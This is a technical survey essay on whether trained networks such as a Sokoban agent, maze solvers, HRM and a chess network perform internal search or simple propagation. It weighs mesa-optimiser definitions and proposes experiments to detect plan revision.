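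Scale improves answers given in one forward pass, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained many models from scratch and asked them questions that required following one link in a text and then retrieving a birth year. Most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came with the question. On school maths problems, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that accuracy without written steps rose from 23.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 39.9% for Qwen-2.5-32B.

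The number of layers limits this kind of computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for the Gemma 3 models. These bounds hold for any setting of the weights, but they don't predict what a model will learn to compute in training.

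Xu and colleagues measured that second quantity in April 2026 using the star graphs described earlier, where the answer is the first node of the correct branch. The table gives the longest branch length at which each model did better than chance.

| Model | Preparation | Nodes per branch |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million weights) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
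| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The figure for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, is probably a lower bound, because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it. However, "better than chance" is a lenient standard, since a model passed if it beat guessing at just one number of branches. Larger models handled many branches much better than long ones.

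Training limits how many steps ahead a model can plan more than its number of layers does. No model fine-tuned directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes did better than chance, but some models fine-tuned on shorter branches did better than chance on branches of up to eight. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, and after only 20 training updates these models solved branches that needed twenty steps.

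The strongest hint of a partial plan in these models comes from their wrong answers on longer branches. The fine-tuned models often named a node further along the correct branch instead of the first one, and for Qwen-2.5-7B such answers made up 95% of the errors. A model would make this mistake if it climbed back from the target but stopped early, as the tree network does when the root is too many edges away. Xu and colleagues didn't trace this climb inside the large models, so the only evidence for it there is the models' answers.

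## When stepwise plan growth counts as search

Some researchers say that a network searches as its plan grows, while others describe a similar process as a spreading signal. They disagree partly because definitions of search differ in what they require besides a growing plan.

### The definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term mesa-optimiser. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the optimising. Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation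 is "notoriously difficult to define". He mentioned rival approaches such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals if that helps to predict it.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit model of the world that the agent can consult. The game-playing program MuZero has such a model and uses it to run a tree search. Bush and colleagues dropped this condition because a model-free agent has no separate model. Instead of a model, they require only that the agent predict consequences somehow.

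An appendix to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* splits a search algorithm into four components: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic that decides which state to expand next, and a value function that decides which plan to finally follow. In A*, the heuristic is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and the value function is the length of the finished path. Taufeeque and colleagues used a shorter definition in 2024, in which a search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They distinguished search from having a plan, since an agent can follow a plan without ever comparing it with another.

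LaValle's textbook has the loosest definition, which counts as search any procedure that expands states until it reaches a goal. The table applies these definitions to six procedures, and several of the classifications are debatable.

| Procedure | Textbook | Four components | Plans formed, evaluated and followed | Candidates scored on an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood-fill that steers a walker | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
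| Dead-end filling (DT-Net) | No | No | No | No |
| Looped transformer on a ring | Trivially | No | No | No |
| Path-merging transformer | Yes | Partly | Partly | Arguably |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, over squares | Mostly | Mostly | Disputed |
| Chess network | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | Partly |

Each node in the ring network has one successor, so there are no alternatives to choose between. DT-Net only removes cells, without scoring routes or predicting the results of moves. The path-merging transformer expands sets of reachable nodes, but its only value function checks whether a set contains the goal.

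Flood-fill has all four components, because it expands the cells of a maze in order of their distance from the start, as A* does when it estimates the remaining distance as zero everywhere. An agent that always walks to a lower flood-fill number also comes close to meeting the conditions of Bush and colleagues, because each number predicts how many steps remain and the agent uses these predictions to choose its moves.

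Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether flood-fill is search depends on what counts as a score and as a candidate. Depth-first search, a standard example of search, has no graded score and only checks whether it has reached the goal. If that check counts as an objective, a flood-fill that stops at the goal has one too. Requiring a candidate to be a whole route would exclude flood-fill, which never holds one, but it would also exclude breadth-first search as usually implemented, which stores only each state's predecessor.

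Defining optimisers by their internal structure can also classify two procedures differently even if they behave identically. CRAM, the maze solver with 18 weights, fits the definition well because it accepts changes that lower an energy, but a program that makes the same moves by counting neighbours does not. Changing CRAM's energy changes what it searches for, whereas the other program would need a new rule to produce a different result.

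### Definitions that include too much

The chess network scores every legal move and outputs the highest-scoring one. If that were enough for search, every image classifier would search too, since it scores all its labels and picks one. A reader of *Searching for Searching for Search*, a forum essay, made this argument about language models, which score every token in their vocabulary. The essay's author replied that the search would have to be over probability distributions, and that a model can produce one distribution without search.

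The chess network differs from a classifier because its score for a move depends on later moves in the line. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner contrasts programs that build a big explicit search tree with a network that gets one forward pass per move. A programmer can list the candidates in a tree, but has to infer the network's candidates from experiments.

The essay also tries to define search broadly enough to cover three quite different methods: generating random options and keeping the best, gradient descent, and binary search. It defines search roughly as a process that makes an initial set of options from its input, repeatedly makes new sets from the old ones, and ends by choosing an action. The author thinks this definition covers everything that should count as search, but calls it useless because it gives no guidance on what to look for in a network.

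The essay borrows a distinction from Abram Demski. A selection process can produce and score arbitrary candidates, while a control process produces only one. Demski treats the distinction as a continuum. A thermostat, for example, is a controller, but it can also be described as searching over "up" and "down". DT-Net is near the control end because it keeps correcting a single labelling of the maze. The Sokoban agent is somewhere in between because it can hold several partial routes at once, but only routes that its filters can grow from boxes and targets.

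The author suggests looking for smaller operations rather than a whole search. These include generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing, modifying, merging and selecting options. They describe the networks better than a yes or no on whether the networks search. DT-Net mostly eliminates options. The path-merging transformer merges them and then selects. HRM, the recurrent Sudoku solver, modifies one complete answer. The Sokoban agent generates routes and eliminates some, and directions compete at each square until one remains. The author admits that the same process can be labeled in more than one way, because merging two options gives the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other.

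### Five observations that also fit flood-fill

Arguments that a network searches often rely on how its solution forms, or on what happens when researchers give it more time or a different problem, and flood-fill passes all the usual tests of these kinds.

| Observation | Flood-fill | A network that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The solution grows step by step | The wave moves one cell per round | Sokoban agent, whose arrows lengthen over the ticks |
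| More ticks help | The start has no number until the wave arrives | Sokoban agent, which solves more levels after thinking steps |
| It works on larger instances | The same rule works at any size, given enough rounds | Maze networks trained on 9×9 mazes that solve 201×201 ones |
| It stops at walls | Wall cells never get a number | Sokoban agent, whose routes end at negative marks |
| It responds to a moved goal | The numbers change to fit the new goal | Maze networks with recall, which correct the route in a few ticks |

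The last row holds for a flood-fill that recomputes every cell in every round. In the six-cell corridor from the background, the numbers first settle with the goal at G. The goal then moves to B, at the other end. B is now fixed at 0, and in each round every other cell becomes one more than its lowest neighbour's value in the previous round.

| Round | B | A | S | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
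| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

At round 0, the lowest neighbour of S is C, so a walker at S would still head for the old goal. After one round, the lowest neighbour is A, so the walker would turn back and head for A. The other numbers take four more rounds to settle, and a recording of them would show a new plan replacing an old one.

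These observations rule out some explanations, such as recall of stored answers, which should not take more ticks when the goal is farther away. They are good evidence of step-by-step computation, but none of them distinguishes search from flood-fill.

### Squares and arrangements

It is more useful to ask what the signal spreads over than whether to call the process search or propagation, since the name doesn't change what the process can solve. In a maze, the walker's position is the whole state of the problem. An 8-by-8 maze has at most 64 states, so a signal that spreads from square to square can reach all of them, and flood-fill is certain to find a shortest route.

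In Sokoban, the state also includes the boxes. Four interchangeable boxes can stand on 64 squares in

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 / 24 = 635,376

ways, and the agent can stand on any of the other 60 squares. That gives about 38 million arrangements on a board without walls. Walls reduce the number, but even a board with only 30 open squares has 712,530.

Flood-fill also works on arrangements. Each arrangement links to every arrangement reachable in one move, and marks spread along these links from the starting arrangement. The first marked arrangement with every box on a target gives a shortest solution. This is breadth-first search, and an ordinary computer can run it on a board of this size.

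The Sokoban agent can't be doing this with one mark per arrangement. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers per square in memory and passes on another 32, for a total of 12,288 numbers on an 8-by-8 board. The marks researchers have found in it refer to squares, and two kinds of mover, four directions and two time ranges (near and far moves) give 1,024 possible marks for the whole board.

Spreading marks over squares solves a simplified problem, in which each box needs an open route to some target and the other boxes are out of the way. A solution to that problem can fail on the real board. In the corridor levels, a box on the nearest target blocks the corridor to the other box. Each box has a correct one-square route to its own target, but the plan fails if the first box is on its target while the agent is outside the corridor and the second box is still unsolved. No single square's mark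 describes that arrangement.

The agent solves many of these levels when it gets extra ticks, so it does more than run a separate flood-fill for each box. Its walking and pushing plans influence each other, and its separate channels for near and far moves store some of the order of moves. As far as anyone has traced the mechanism, the network corrects a map of squares rather than stepping through arrangements of the whole board.

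This doesn't rule out that the agent is searching. The essay *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues that people rarely list complete solutions. A chess player may look for threats, and a traveller knows that a long trip will involve an airport before choosing a flight. The essay leaves open what trained networks learn, and allows that transformers may rely on a large collection of heuristics instead of searching. But if a network did search over constraints or simplified subproblems, its candidates might not correspond to solutions, and an experiment that looks only for complete plans held side by side would miss the search.

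They also suggest measuring how far a procedure narrows down its options and asking what does the narrowing. Picking one option out of 2^N takes N bits. The median solution in the Sokoban training set has 30 moves, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. With four directions per move, there are 4³⁰ sequences of that length, so picking one takes 60 bits. Part of the narrowing comes from the walls, and part from habits fixed in training, such as extending a route straight ahead before turning. Marks that spread over squares do much of the rest with little computation, because a few hundred of them can represent an enormous number of move sequences at once, but some combinations of marks can't be carried out in full.

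### What PSPACE-completeness implies

Papers on this agent often mention that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which Culberson proved in 1997. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with input size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

The theorem concerns boards of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that any particular 8-by-8 level is hard, and 38 million arrangements is a small number for a computer. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent must search to play well on 8-by-8 boards.

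A fixed rule that spreads marks over squares does an amount of work proportional to n² per round on an n-by-n board. If such a rule solved every level within a polynomial number of rounds, every problem in PSPACE would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which hardly any complexity theorist expects. So the rule almost certainly fails on some levels or needs more than a polynomial number of rounds. By contrast, shortest routes through mazes can be found in polynomial time, so a simple network can solve mazes of every size correctly.

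The same theorem applies to breadth-first search over arrangements, which needs exponential time and memory in the worst case but will solve any solvable level if it runs long enough. Propagation over squares stops improving once the marks have settled, so giving the agent very long thinking times can help distinguish the two. On ordinary medium levels, the agent stops improving by about sixteen thinking steps, as one would expect if its marks settle.

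One larger level, from a collection made for human players, does not fit this pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent solved it only after 128 thinking steps, or 384 ticks. Even at one square per tick, a mark could have crossed the board many times in that time, so a single wave from the boxes and targets can't explain the delay. The network may have kept trying different combinations of routes, or its activations may have drifted until a workable plan appeared. This is only one level, and nobody has traced what happened during those ticks.

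### The Sokoban agent as a learned optimiser

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post by the team behind the pacing study, presented the agent as the clear-cut example of a mesa-optimiser that the field had lacked, mainly because extra time improves its play. The team's paper from the same year was more careful, concluding from the agent's behaviour that the network very probably runs a search algorithm but adding that "we cannot rule out multi-step heuristics".

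A multi-step heuristic here would be a rule of thumb that uses a wider part of the board with each tick. Extra ticks would then help by giving the rule more information, even though the network never compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. The network's whole-board summaries already let distant squares affect each other, and the ResNet, which covers a much larger area in one pass, plays worse. They rightly called this evidence weak. The summaries are too coarse to show where a distant wall stands, and the ResNet differs from the agent in other ways, such as having no memory.

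Their probes gave them conclusive evidence that a plan controls the agent's moves but "very little evidence in favor of search", because they had not found the agent holding two plans at once or a score for each plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The word "agentic" excludes an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input. The new evidence comes from the network's weights. It answers the first of the two objections from 2024 because, in the level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes are present in the network at the same time.

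The paper answers the second objection by treating the strength of the marks as a value function that rates moving in a given direction from a given square. Its reasons are that targets raise the strength, obstacles lower it, and the direction with the strongest marks is chosen. The paper acknowledges that these values differ from the training reward, because the reward penalises every move while the strength of a route's marks doesn't reflect its length. It regards the difference as benign and as an example of a learned goal that departs from the reward.

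One can read the same fact the other way. If the marks don't register length, the preference for short routes may not be a goal at all but a side effect of routes growing at similar speeds. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system uses inside its algorithm from the objective that its behaviour appears to serve, and note that even a brick has one of the latter kind. Two further findings from 2024 favour this reading:

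- In a level with two equally good walking paths to a box, the agent took three steps along one path, turned round and followed the other. An agent that compared the cost of the two plans would have kept going.
- The network's estimate of future reward does seem to reflect length. Linear probes could recover over 95% of its variation from activations averaged across the board, probably by counting the squares that the agent will visit. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no such estimate for separate routes.

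So the network has something like an evaluation of its current plan, as well as competing routes, but researchers have not found that it applies the evaluation to those routes. There is a strong case that the agent generates alternatives and settles on one. The case that it explicitly represents an objective, as the definition of Hubinger and colleagues requires, is weaker because it depends on counting local mark strengths as the objective.

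The researcher who recognised dead-end filling in a maze network also called the network a learned optimiser, in a technical sense, because it will connect any two endpoints. This relies on a criterion that NicholasKees and janus call retargetability, which means that someone can change a procedure's goal without changing the procedure. The network doesn't qualify under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, because it has no candidates or scores. It does qualify under retargetability, but so does plain flood-fill, and the network's only possible goals are pairs of squares.

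Retargeting would be a good test of the Sokoban agent too. Eight of its channels mainly mark where the targets are. If the agent has a general procedure for reaching whatever those channels mark, then writing a target's mark on an ordinary square and erasing the real one should make it push a box to the newly marked square. The analysis of its filters suggests that the picture of the board also feeds target positions directly into the path channels, in which case the edit would have to change those signals as well. Success would show that the agent's goal can be separated from its route-building, which matters for safety because researchers could then read or change the goal directly. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

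## Whether revising a partial plan separates search from propagation

Flood-fill reproduces the usual observations about how a plan grows, but on an unchanging maze it only adds marks, so revision looks like a better sign of search. Suppose a network lays down the route S-A-B, removes it, and then lays down S-C-D-G. The maze has not changed, so after building the first route the network must have gained information that counted against it. On this view, the network generated a candidate, evaluated it, rejected it and chose another, which is search.

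Bush and colleagues reason similarly about the Sokoban agent. They treat avoiding or improving bad plans as the evidence that an agent evaluates its plans, and they compare the agent's corrections to the "aha moments" in the written reasoning of the language model DeepSeek-R1. The checklist that Du and Chung used to grade teams of AI researchers also separates revision from growth, with one item on whether the plan improves over the ticks and another on whether the agent revises a plan when its route is "infeasible or inferior".

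The word "inferior" is already a problem, because flood-fill is no longer purely additive when steps have different costs. Here the numbers are step costs, and two paths lead from S to G.

```
S --1-- X --3-- G
S --1-- Y --1-- Z --1-- G
```

In each round, every cell takes the lowest total of step cost plus neighbour's value, starting from 0 at G.

| Round | X | Z | Y | S | Route from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
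| 1 | 3 | 1 | | | none yet |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | S-X-G |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | S-Y-Z-G |

A rule that only takes a minimum over neighbours can still produce a complete route and then replace it with a better one. The argument for search therefore has to rest on evidence that a partial route was removed because it failed, not just that the plan changed.

### Changes in the reading

A decoded plan can change even when the network hasn't revised its plan, because a probe reports only the class with the highest score. If "down" leads "right" by 0.41 to 0.40 at one tick and trails it by the same margin at the next, the arrow in a picture of the plan changes direction. The pictures by Bush and colleagues show only the winning class, so they can't rule this out for any single arrow. For a whole route to vanish this way, the scores for many arrows would have to be nearly tied at once.

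Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tried to filter out such flicker. They gave the looped language model Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and read its preferred answer after each of 30 ticks. They counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three ticks in a row and a different option, which became the final answer, later did the same. When the wrong options were plausible, 32% of cases counted as backtracking, and the model was 34% more accurate in these than in the rest. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye conclude that the model searches.

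Two scores that never interact can meet the same definition. For example, option A might collect evidence quickly, with a score of 1 − 0.5^t after t ticks, while option B collects more evidence slowly, with a score of 2(1 − 0.9^t). A leads for the first six ticks, and B leads from the seventh on, when it scores 1.04 against A's 0.99. If the slow evidence is also more reliable, cases with a switch will tend to be more accurate. In Huginn, nearly half of the switches still ended on a wrong answer. Cui and Ye varied the questions but not the activations, so their results don't show that the early favourite influenced what came later.

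Being able to read "this plan is wrong" from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses that evaluation. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes on HRM, the recurrent puzzle model, to predict, among other things, whether a Sudoku answer breaks a rule and whether a maze route is valid. The probes were about 90% accurate at the last tick, but erasing the directions they used harmed HRM no more than erasing random ones. HRM may still use the information, because Rodrigues and Kang also found signs that it spreads what it needs widely over its activations.

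The evidence from the Sokoban agent is stronger here because the experimenters changed the activations. Whether the agent kept a route in its plan often depended on the sign of the mark beside it.

### Removal without a trial

Dead-end filling also removes cells, but it does so without trying any paths. It can be compared step by step, on the corridor B–A–S–C–D–G, with a depth-first search that happens to try A first.

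| Step | Dead-end filling: cells left | Depth-first search: current path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B A S C D G | S |
| 1 | A S C D G | S A |
| 2 | S C D G | S A B |
| 3 | finished | S A |
| 4 | | S |
| 5 | | S C |
| 6 | | S C D |
| 7 | | S C D G |

Dead-end filling and the depth-first search both remove B and then A, so counting removals doesn't distinguish them, but checking when C and D appear in the plan does. In dead-end filling, C and D are in the plan from the start, and no cell is ever added. The depth-first search adds them only after removing A, extending the plan from S, the last junction on the failed path.

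The removals also have different causes. A search that tries C first has nothing to remove, but dead-end filling always erases A and B.

Timing can also help distinguish search from dead-end filling. Dead-end filling clears a blind corridor of L cells in L rounds, while a search takes 2L steps because it has to go in and come back. If a network's marks move equally fast in both directions, the time to clear a blind corridor should grow twice as fast with length under a search that retreats as under dead-end filling.

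### A retreat made of spreading marks

The Sokoban agent's recordings look like the right-hand column of the table, but its retreat is also a spreading signal, which the same filters that lengthen routes carry back from the wall. So one could describe the whole episode as the propagation of positive and negative marks.

This objection would also rule out depth-first search, which can run as a fixed local rule too. Each cell records whether it is unvisited, on the path or closed, and which neighbour the path came from. One cell on the path is the head. If the head has an unvisited neighbour, it points to one, which becomes the new head. If it has none, it closes, and the previous cell on the path becomes the head. Every update depends only on a cell and its neighbours, so a small convolutional network could carry it out, and the path it records would match the table exactly.

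Almost any search that a network of 3×3 filters performs is a spreading signal at the level of the filters. The same process can be both propagation and search, because "propagation" describes how the squares get their values and "search" describes what the changing values accomplish.

What matters, then, is whether the removal has the features that distinguish the search from dead-end filling in the table:

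- It depends on a commitment. Had the network not laid down this route, there would have been nothing to withdraw.
- The failure of that particular route triggers it.
- An alternative follows, starting from the last junction.

The retreat on the 20×20 Sokoban level appears to meet all of these conditions. The network's equations give some support even to the dependence on a commitment. The stored value behind a wall square's mark rises when a route extends onto the square, so a wall that no route reaches should produce a much weaker negative mark. But in the maze networks, a dead end gets its negative mark before any route arrives.

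These conditions exclude revisions that happen for other reasons. The chess network drops some winning moves because it learned to prefer safe ones. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the dropped line ends in checkmate, so the line can't have failed. HRM also abandons answers in the sudden jumps between resting states that Ren and Liu described. These jumps involve no junction, and nothing so far shows that a broken rule triggers them.

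### Search that never backtracks

The conditions also exclude some standard search procedures, such as breadth-first search, which keeps all its candidates open at once and never needs to withdraw one. So although passing the test is some evidence of search, a network that fails it may still be searching in another way.

CRAM, the small energy-based solver, shows how narrow the test is. On mazes it only fills in dead ends, but on Sudoku Hoover and colleagues start four runs from random digits and let each run change one cell at a time, with some randomness to help it escape bad arrangements. The program stops when any board's energy falls below a threshold taken from the training solutions. This is search by almost any definition, since it generates whole candidates, scores them and keeps the first that passes. But a run has no last junction to return to, and it can replace any digit at any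 time, including a correct one.

A one-sided test is still useful for the path-finding networks in the cases above. They build routes from pieces, and a depth-first kind of search is one of the likelier alternatives to flooding.

### A test protocol

The three conditions can be turned into a set of experiments on a single network.

1. **Record the partial plan after every tick, as connected routes.** Accuracy per cell hides broken routes. When Rodrigues and Kang set HRM's answer state to zero at every tick, its accuracy on single maze cells barely moved, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points. The recordings should include ordinary levels, since handmade ones can't show how often revision happens.

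2. **Count removals that a new branch follows.** A route should count as a commitment only if it lasts several ticks, as in the rule that Cui and Ye used, and if editing it changes what the network does. An event is then the loss of the route's end, followed within a few ticks by growth from the last junction. Removals with no new branch need a separate count.

3. **Run the same counter on propagation baselines.** These should include flood-fill, dead-end filling and the version with unequal step costs. They also have to move as many squares per tick as the network does. Take a blind corridor of six cells and a network whose marks move three squares per tick. Dead-end filling at that speed clears the corridor in two ticks, and a retreat takes four. A baseline that moves one square per tick would need six, and the network's retreat would look too fast to be a retreat.

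4. **Block the route after the network has committed to it.** A new plan alone proves little, since a flood-fill that recomputes every cell also finds a way round a new wall. A better design uses two copies of the same board, with the network committed to a different route in each, and then blocks one of the routes. Only the copy committed to the blocked route should show a removal. Without a block, value iteration would end with the same values in both copies, whatever it started from.

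5. **Disable the removal signal.** If the retreat is causal, the failed route should stay and the alternative should not grow. Routes that meet no obstacle should form as before, which would show that the edit hasn't simply damaged the filters. Setting the negative mark to zero is cleaner than making it positive.

6. **Include loops and conflicting subgoals.** A loop defeats dead-end filling, so a network that picks one side must be using some other method. Conflicting subgoals, such as two boxes heading for one target, are harder still. Each route is sound on its own, and no wall marks either of them as a failure.

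The choice of mazes determines how much the recordings can reveal. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) trains a transformer to write out the steps of five maze-solving strategies, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and dead-end filling. Its 8×8 mazes have a solution of at least 12 cells, force the depth-first search to backtrack at least once, and make the breadth-first search visit at least three cells off the route. These requirements would also suit a study of activations, because they remove the mazes in which a lucky search and a flood-fill look alike. But the mazes have no loops, so they would cover only part of the protocol.

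### Parts that researchers have tried

No network has been through the whole protocol. The table shows how far the existing experiments go.

| Part | Sokoban agents | Maze networks with recall | HRM | Chess network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan recorded as it forms | Yes | Yes, a few mazes | Yes | Top moves per layer |
| Removals with a new branch counted | No | No | No | No |
| Propagation baseline | No | Yes, final answers only | No | No |
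| Route blocked after commitment | Yes, five levels | No, only the goal moved | No | No |
| Removal signal disabled | Yes, at walls | No | No | Yes, the preference for safety |
| Loops or conflicting subgoals | Yes, pictures only | Yes, loops | No | No |

The maze networks give the clearest negative result, because DT-Net's answers match those of dead-end filling almost everywhere, even on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues compared only the answers, but they cite earlier work that gives some evidence that the intermediate steps match too. The networks also recover after their hidden state is swapped, which suggests that earlier commitments have no lasting effect on their answers.

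The Sokoban agents have come closest to passing. Flipping the sign of negative marks usually stopped the removal in the long-term channels, but the experiment didn't measure whether a new branch followed. The results on levels with added walls and with two boxes for one target came from a different trained copy of the network.

There is also some evidence that commitments matter in Sokoban, since the agents sometimes kept to a longer route they had already settled on when a shorter one was available. But commitment alone is not search, because a signal that locks in whatever arrives first would behave the same way.

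The lack of a baseline is the most serious gap. Without one, nobody can say how many of the agent's removals a simple rule would also produce, such as one that spreads marks over squares and selects the strongest direction. Counting the removals first would take fairly little work. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed is public, and they have labelled its path channels, so a program could record routes on thousands of ordinary levels without training any probes.
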